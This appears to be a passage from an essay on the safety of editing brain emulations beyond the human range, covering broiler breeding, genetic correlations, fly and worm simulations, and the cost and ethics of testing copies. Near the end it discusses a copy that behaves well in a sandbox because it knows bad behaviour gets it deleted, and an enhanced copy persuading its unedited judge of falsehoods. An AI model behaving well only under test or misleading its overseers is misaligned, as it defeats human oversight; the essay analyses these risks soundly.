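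Selective breeding has had severe side effects in broilers. Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) examined 51,000 British broilers at about 40 days old, shortly before slaughter. Nearly 28% walked badly and about 3% could hardly walk. Fast growth also raises a bird's need for oxygen, so the right side of its heart has to push more blood through the lungs. In some birds the right side enlarges and fails, and fluid collects in the abdomen. This affected roughly 1 broiler in 20 in the mid-1990s. Breeding birds have to live much longer than an ordinary broiler's six weeks or so, and they become obese and infertile if they eat as much as they want. Farmers therefore ration their food strictly, which leaves the birds hungry for much of their lives.

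These animals are evidence for both sides of the argument about the human range. Selective breeding can push a target trait tens of SDs beyond anything in nature, which few people would have predicted from looking at wild chickens. But the animal may then be viable only with a short life and a controlled diet.

### Why distance makes side effects worse

The biologist PZ Myers objected that Hsu's proposal would have side effects. *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) quotes his argument that if 10,000 genes affect intelligence, that is about half of all human genes, so many of them must also do other things. He imagines a novice who wants a fast car, learns that nearly every part affects its speed, and chooses each part for speed alone, which would presumably mean very light brakes.

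How much this matters depends on whether the side effects tend to change a trait in the same direction. In the example of 10,000 coins, turning 300 tails into heads raises intelligence by 6 SD. If each coin also moves a second trait, such as blood pressure, up or down at random by the same amount, the side effects largely cancel. The second trait typically changes by √300 ≈ 17 coins, or 0.35 SD, so sharing genes is not much of a problem in that case.

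If the traits have a genetic correlation r, however, the side effects accumulate, and the expected change in the second trait is

r × (change in the selected trait).

If two traits have a correlation of −0.1, raising one by 7 SD lowers the other by 0.7 SD, which most people would tolerate. Raising it by 40 SD lowers the other by 4 SD, which could be crippling. A correlation too weak to matter within the human range can therefore become important far outside it. This calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same, but selection can change it in either direction.

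GeneSmith and kman report that most genetic correlations between diseases are between 0 and 5%, and that most of the rest are favourable, so editing against one disease slightly reduces others. The good mental health of highly intelligent people, discussed earlier, also suggests that no large unfavourable correlation exists. This evidence makes GeneSmith and kman's target of +7 SD look fairly safe from gradual side effects, but it is little guide to sudden ones, such as a heart that copes with every body size up to some limit and then fails.

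### Breeders who did not select for health

GeneSmith and kman accept that modern chickens are unhealthy, but attribute this to breeders caring about health only as far as it affects productivity. Parents would choose differently. An editor who wanted a clever and healthy child could include both goals in the score and accept a smaller gain in intelligence.

Later breeding supports this reply. Dinah Kapell and colleagues (2012) studied 25 years of records from a company that bred for growth and against leg disorders at the same time, and found that the disorders became less common. In American dairy cattle, milk yield rose for decades while fertility fell. After breeders began selecting for fertility as well in 2003, fertility stopped falling and then partly recovered, while milk yield kept rising. For human embryos, gwern calculates in *Embryo selection* that selecting on several traits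 at once gives a larger total benefit than selecting on IQ alone, even after allowing for correlations between the traits.

So a large change can probably be made without causing poor health, but traits that nobody measures do seem to get worse by default. Breeders began selecting for stronger legs after they had produced lame birds, which they could do because lameness is easy to see and appears within weeks. A harm that took 50 years to appear, or that no one had thought to look for, would have continued.

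Selecting for health also requires animals that differ in health. A breeder can compare thousands of birds, keep the few that are both heavy and healthy, and slaughter the rest. Producing a successful modern breed involves a very large number of failures, which nobody would accept among children.

### Small steps and long jumps

Selective breeding also has an advantage over a one-time edit because it proceeds in small steps. The Illinois strains moved apart by about 0.3 SD per generation, so each new plant differed only slightly from parents that had already grown and set seed. An editor who moved a child 7 SD in one step would be attempting a change that took those breeders more than 20 generations, with no intermediate generations to observe.

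On the toy curve, a breeder who starts at x = 0 and keeps the best performers will reach the peak performance of 16 at x = 4 and stop there, because offspring beyond it do worse. The breeder does not need a theory of the curve to do this. An editor who trusts the straight line and jumps to x = 8 ends up with a performance of 0. The maize and chickens are therefore strong evidence that the necessary genetic variation exists, but weaker evidence that anyone could have worked out the genome of a modern broiler by studying junglefowl.

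This also explains how breeders could go so far beyond the natural range. Each generation became the observed population for the next, as in Brennan's gradual enhancement. Breeders relied on small steps and frequent checks. They left the natural range early, and after that it gave them no guidance.

An engineer could use this method on an emulation, which would also be free of bodily limits such as the size of the birth canal. Benson-Tilsen lists other obstacles to very high intelligence that would remain, such as too little capacity in the bundle of fibres joining the brain's two halves, or interference between groups of neurons. An edited emulation would also go without the adjustment during growth that helps each new generation of animals cope with its genes.

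### Selecting for a mind

Breeders have seldom selected for thinking, and the best-known attempt had discouraging results. From the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats by how many wrong turns they took in a maze. After seven generations his "bright" and "dull" strains hardly overlapped, and further selection achieved little. In 1949 Lloyd Searle gave their descendants a range of tasks and found that the bright rats were not cleverer in general. Tryon's maze scores had only partly measured the ability he wanted to breed for, because the bright rats were keener on the food used as a reward and the dull rats were frightened of parts of the apparatus.

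Benson-Tilsen warns of the same failure in people. A test that tracks intelligence among ordinary people may stop tracking it after strong selection for high scores on it. Intelligence itself may also stop being a good guide to what makes someone's life go well.

Character may be even harder to predict, because the additive model seems to fit it poorly. The genetic similarity between siblings in a trait should be about half that between identical twins if the effects of single variants add up, but only a quarter if the trait depends on pairs of variants. GeneSmith and kman think personality depends mostly on such interactions. A commenter on their essay offers an explanation based on chess programs that learn by playing millions of games against themselves. One program's goal might be checkmate alone, while another's also includes capturing pawns. Programs with identical goals end up playing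 alike, but so much learning comes between goals and style that small changes in goals can lead to quite different styles, with no simple rule connecting the two.

People may be similar, with inborn drives instead of the goals and decades of experience instead of the games. Another participant doubted this, arguing that even a complicated relationship should look roughly additive for small differences. If the first view is right, researchers could have a score that predicts intelligence well years before they have a useful one for kindness.

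That would be a poor starting point for a large enhancement. The near-zero correlation between intelligence and agreeableness, mentioned earlier, is reassuring only for small changes. If the breeders' formula applied to an emulation, and the true correlation were −0.05, raising intelligence by 7 SD would lower agreeableness by about a third of an SD. Raising it by 40 SD, the amount by which breeders raised the weight of chickens, would lower agreeableness by 2 SD. A farmer can see that a bird is limping, but tests of memory and reasoning might not reveal that an emulation had become that much less kind.

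## Testing changed parameters on copies of an emulation

The makers of an emulation could save its state, change a parameter in a copy, watch what happened, and go back to the saved version if the copy went wrong. Breeders could check each generation before producing the next, but they could never return an animal to its earlier state. Experiments on copies could replace observations of people, so they might validate even a value that no healthy person has ever had. Nobody can try this on a human emulation yet, but researchers have varied the parameters of simulated flies and worms.

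### One free parameter in the fly brain

The fly brain model built by Shiu and colleagues has one free parameter, the strength of a synapse. They set it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. The rest of the model came from the wiring map, earlier models and recordings, and predictions of which chemical each neuron releases.

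They then checked the model against living flies. In the largest experiment, they engineered flies so that red light switched on one type of neuron, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. They did this for 106 types. The model predicted that 11 would lift it, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 also lifted it. The model was right about 101 types, but predicting no response every time would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% matched the results in living flies. Excluding this experiment, 84% did.

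The model also predicted that one group of taste neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong, and living flies behaved that way. This was surprising because biologists had thought that these neurons attracted flies to weak salt.

To see how much the results depended on their assumptions, Shiu and colleagues changed the model and compared it with the same animal data.

| Change to the model | Predictions that agreed with living flies |
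|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Every synapse 30% weaker | 85% |
| Every synapse 30% stronger | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% weaker | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% stronger | 89% |

When the team weakened the model's synapses, they also increased the sensory input to compensate. The model's apparent robustness therefore shows that a brain with weaker synapses can work if something else changes too, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of changing one parameter alone. Even with the increased input, water-sensing neurons became significantly worse at triggering feeding. The overall score fell by only six percentage points, so an engineer who checked only that score could miss damage to a single ability.

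Changing the sign of a connection did more damage. Glutamate can excite or inhibit a fly's neurons, but in the model it always inhibits them. When the team made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the experiment with 106 types rose from 1% to 16%.

A later *Drosophila* study, *From perception to valence*, adjusted the synaptic strength to control how far taste signals spread through the simulated brain. Nobody has measured a single correct value for this strength. Tests like these can show that a model still behaves like a fly at a given strength, but not whether any real fly has that strength.

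### A simulated fly that passed the wrong test

BAAIWorm, the worm model, has many more adjustable parameters. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the model's makers tuned the connection strengths and delays until the neurons' electrical behaviour matched recordings from worms, then connected the network to a simulated body with 96 muscles. Altering the synapses changed how the body moved. But *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than of everything the nervous system does. A change that leaves the simulated crawl intact could still ruin something outside the model, such as egg-laying.

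The simulated walking fly built by Minnick and colleagues shows how a fault can go undetected in a test even when the model performs the behaviour. They kept all of Shiu's parameters. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which the fly needs to remember smells. In the model, it activated 68%. The simulated fly still found 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas with walls. It also seemed to learn, since all 20 simulated flies reached the source before training and none did after the team had paired the odour with a punishment signal.

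The team found the fault through a control experiment in which they gave the punishment without any odour. The flies still avoided the odour afterwards, because their Kenyon cells had kept firing when there was nothing to smell, which allowed punishment alone to weaken the synapses. After the team cut the signals from one class of neuron to 15% of their original strength, the flies learned to avoid the odour only when it came together with the punishment.

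Checking the model against the natural range would have caught the original fault, but it would also have rejected the repaired fly. In the arena, where the odour drove every smell receptor at once, 68% of the repaired fly's Kenyon cells still fired. The fly learned properly anyway because most of those cells went quiet when the odour was gone. This is good evidence for testing, since an experiment revealed the property that mattered and a check against the natural range would not have. However, the experiment worked only because somebody thought of the right control.

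The choice of values to test also matters. All 20 flies still reached the odour after training with a learning rate of 0.00001, but none did with 0.00003. Raising the rate 800-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.08, made almost no further difference to the fly's preference, so someone who tried only these higher values would conclude that the parameter hardly matters.

The size of a change also predicted its effect poorly. After the team removed 20% of the neurons at random, the flies still found 2.5 of 3 sources on average. When the team removed only the 1% with the most synapses, the flies found none and hardly moved their legs.

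Some of the simulated fly's success comes from outside its brain. The network determines whether the fly likes an odour, but a hand-coded rule turns the body towards it or away. With the right software between them, a body can even behave normally when connected to the wrong brain. Minnick and colleagues mention that other researchers connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body through a program trained to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly. Engineers who tested a human emulation in a virtual body would have to make sure they weren't mostly testing the software that connects the two.

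There is no agreed standard for such tests. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its brain model was based on Shiu's, according to The Decoder's *startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, replied that the field needed criteria for success. Zanichelli and colleagues had already asked for tests of how models respond to deliberate disturbances, because recordings of an undisturbed brain often fit many different sets of parameters.

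None of these models could reveal a change of character, because none of them has a character. Most cannot learn, so they also cannot gradually become insane. Minnick's fly model can learn, but only through 8,377 connections of one type, and the team imposed the punishment from outside the model.

### Comparing a person with copies of herself

A human emulation would allow much better experiments. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists some advantages of software: engineers could copy a running mind, repeat a computation exactly, and compare two versions that differ in one component.

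The gain in precision would be large. In an ordinary trial, the treated and untreated people differ from the start, so researchers need many of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of 3 IQ points, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/3)² ≈ 392

people. Copies start out identical, so most of the noise comes from the test itself. If the test has a reliability of 0.9, one person's scores have an SD of about 4.7 points from one sitting to the next. Putting 4.7 in place of 15 reduces the requirement to about 39 copies per group. Every copy could start from the same saved state, so none would have practised the test.

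Unedited copies would also help separate the effects of the edit from those of becoming software. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect that people's personality, needs and goals could shift just because they had left their bodies. Small errors in an emulation's learning rules could also cause drift. Both would affect the unedited copies too, so any further change in the edited copies should come from the edit.

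Numerical errors can also cause confusion. A simulation advances in small time steps, and Linssen and Koene note that overly large steps can make neurons fire in artificial synchrony. An engineer might mistake this for a seizure caused by the edit, but could check by rerunning the same copy with smaller steps.

Linssen and Koene propose a wide range of tests to compare an emulation with the original person, including tests of memory, planning, language, social understanding and the recall of personal memories. An emulation of someone with dyslexia, for example, should be dyslexic. This works less well for enhancement. An edited copy is supposed to reason differently, so the original's scores can't serve as the target for its reasoning, though its honesty and affection for its family should still match the original's. Benson-Tilsen sees a similar difficulty in testing one component at a time,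 because it is unclear what the component's output should be compared with. Linssen and Koene conclude that even a comprehensive set of tests is necessary but not sufficient.

### Slow harms and changed judges

Some kinds of insanity might take months or years to appear. Each edit might also shift goals too slightly for anyone to notice. An edited copy might match the original in a quiet virtual office but break down under strain, much as the crab pacemakers seemed alike until they were heated. To check for this, testers would have to expose copies to loneliness, bereavement and lack of sleep.

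Testers could detect small shifts, but they would need many copies. Suppose each edit reduces compassion by 0.1 SD and psychologists have a test of compassion with a reliability of 0.9. Detecting the effect of one edit would take about 157 copies in each group. After 20 edits the total shift would be 2 SD, which testers could detect with a handful of copies if they compared them with the original person.

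It also matters who makes the comparison. An emulation that edits itself judges the result with a mind that the edit has changed. If it has become less compassionate, it may think it has become more realistic. Engineers could reduce this problem by keeping an unedited copy and asking it to judge the edited one, ideally without telling it which edit they had made. The unedited copy would know better than anyone what the emulation cared about before the edit. But if the edited copy were far more intelligent, the unedited copy might not follow its reasons, and the edited copy might be able to persuade it of things that are false.

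Engineers would presumably run early tests in a sandbox, a closed environment that the copy cannot leave. The researcher who set out the resemblance and mechanism arguments hopes sandbox tests would add to the evidence of safety, but doubts they would be enough on their own. One reason for doubt is that a clever copy may realise it is being tested and that bad behaviour will get it deleted. Restoring the copy after each test would help a little, because testers could offer it the same temptation a thousand times in slightly different forms without it remembering earlier attempts. They still could not be sure it would behave the same way once it had real power.

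### What ten years of observation would cost

Ruling out slow harms would also be expensive. One 2026 estimate is that a human emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that is $40,000 an hour. The emulation could run at up to about five times human speed, so ten years of its life would take two years and cost

2 × 8,766 hours × $40,000 ≈ $700 million.

One healthy copy would be weak evidence that a changed parameter is safe. If a harm affects each copy independently with probability p, the chance that n copies are all unharmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a harm that affects 1 copy in 100, this chance falls to 5% at about 300 copies, so engineers would need about 300 trials without the harm to rule out a harm this common with 95% confidence.

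| Length of the copy's life observed | Real time | Cost per copy | Cost of 300 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 hours | $190,000 | $58 million |
| One month | 6 days | $5.8 million | $1.7 billion |
| One year | 10 weeks | $70 million | $21 billion |
| Ten years | 2 years | $700 million | $210 billion |

A large company could probably afford to test for seizures or confusion on the first day, but probably not for a psychosis that takes ten years to develop. Running all 300 copies at once would take 6 million chips, or 15% of the 40 million assumed in the same estimate to exist worldwide at the end of 2026.

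These figures use present hardware prices, and human emulation is probably decades away. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the ten-year test would cost about $6.6 billion a decade from now, but it might not take any less time. The chips have to exchange results after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, but the calculation alone takes about 11 on the hardware assumed in the estimate. Going faster would require faster chips or more of them, and communication between chips would eventually limit the speed.

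Engineers could also overestimate how much evidence many copies provide. Two copies that receive the same inputs and the same random numbers will behave identically, so 300 such runs amount to one trial. Engineers would have to give the copies experiences as varied as the lives the finished emulation might lead.

All 300 copies would still be copies of one person. Suppose an edit harms 1 person in 100, and every copy of that person, because of some peculiarity in their synapses. If the engineers scan one of the other 99, all 300 trials will show no harm, and the engineers will have learned almost nothing about the risk to anyone else. Testing ten copies each of 30 people would be better, but could rule out only a peculiarity shared by more than about 1 person in 10. Ruling out one found in 1 in 100 would take about 300 different people.

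This matters less to an engineer who wants to enhance only one person, because tests on copies of that person are more informative about them than tests on any number of strangers. It matters a great deal to a company that tests an edit on copies of one volunteer and sells it to everybody.

### The evidence that ordinary lives provide

For parameter values within the human range, human lives already provide a great deal of evidence without any simulation. The Johns Hopkins study of gifted children surveyed roughly 1,600 people at around age 50, who together had lived about 80,000 years. Observing copies for the same total time would cost about $5.6 trillion at present prices. Unlike copies of one emulation, the participants were also different people, and they had gone through illness, divorce and parenthood in the ordinary world.

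The lives of the 1,600 participants are good evidence that high ability is compatible with decades of good health, but weaker evidence about the effects of editing an adult brain. Testing a few dozen copies would give better evidence of whether a particular change to a particular adult causes seizures within a month.

Tests on copies can therefore reveal quick and common harms from the actual edit, inside or outside the human range, while evidence from human lives can reveal slow and rare harms, but only for combinations of parameters that people really have. An engineer who chose a value outside the range would have to do without the human evidence or spend years and billions of dollars on a substitute. Much the same would apply to an engineer who kept each parameter within its human range but created a new combination.

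### The test subject may be a person

Ethical concerns may limit these tests more than money does. Anders Sandberg, in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), argued that researchers should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. On this principle, 300 copies observed for ten years each are 300 people who spend a total of 3,000 years as experimental subjects. A careful engineer would practise on emulated mice first, but they might also be able to suffer.

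Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement on which capacities give a being moral status. Candidates include consciousness, self-awareness and the ability to act on one's own motives. But an emulation good enough to test for subtle changes of character would have to reproduce most of what makes the original a person, so its interests become harder to dismiss as the test becomes more useful.

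Restoring the saved version does not undo the harm. If a copy spends a year in terror, loading a file saved before that year produces someone who never experienced it, but the copy still lived through it. Consent is also difficult. The original can agree to the experiment before being copied, and every copy will remember agreeing. After the edit, a copy may want to withdraw, and it may be unclear whether the edit changed her mind or the experiment is worse than she expected.

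Testers could reduce the harm by starting with a small round. If an edit drives 1 copy in 10 mad, a first round of 29 copies has a 95% chance of including at least one case, and the testers can stop there. If it harms 1 in 100, they will probably have to go further, and a full round of 300 will produce three cases on average. A round of 300 with no cases is reassuring because an edit this risky would usually harm at least one copy in the round, so testing such an edit would usually produce victims before anyone could reject it.

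The testers would also have to decide what to do with the copies afterwards. Deleting a healthy copy who has ten years of her own memories looks very much like killing her. They could pause her instead, and the cost of storage is a weak reason not to. Her synapses would take up an estimated 3 to 5 petabytes, which costs $60,000 to $100,000 a month to store, about as much as running her for two hours. But somebody would then have to decide when, if ever, to start her again.

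A copy damaged by the edit might want to be shut down. Linssen and Koene consider an emulated person who is suffering and asks the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. The testers would have a strong reason to refuse, since a copy that had developed a rare illness after nine years would be the experiment's most valuable result.
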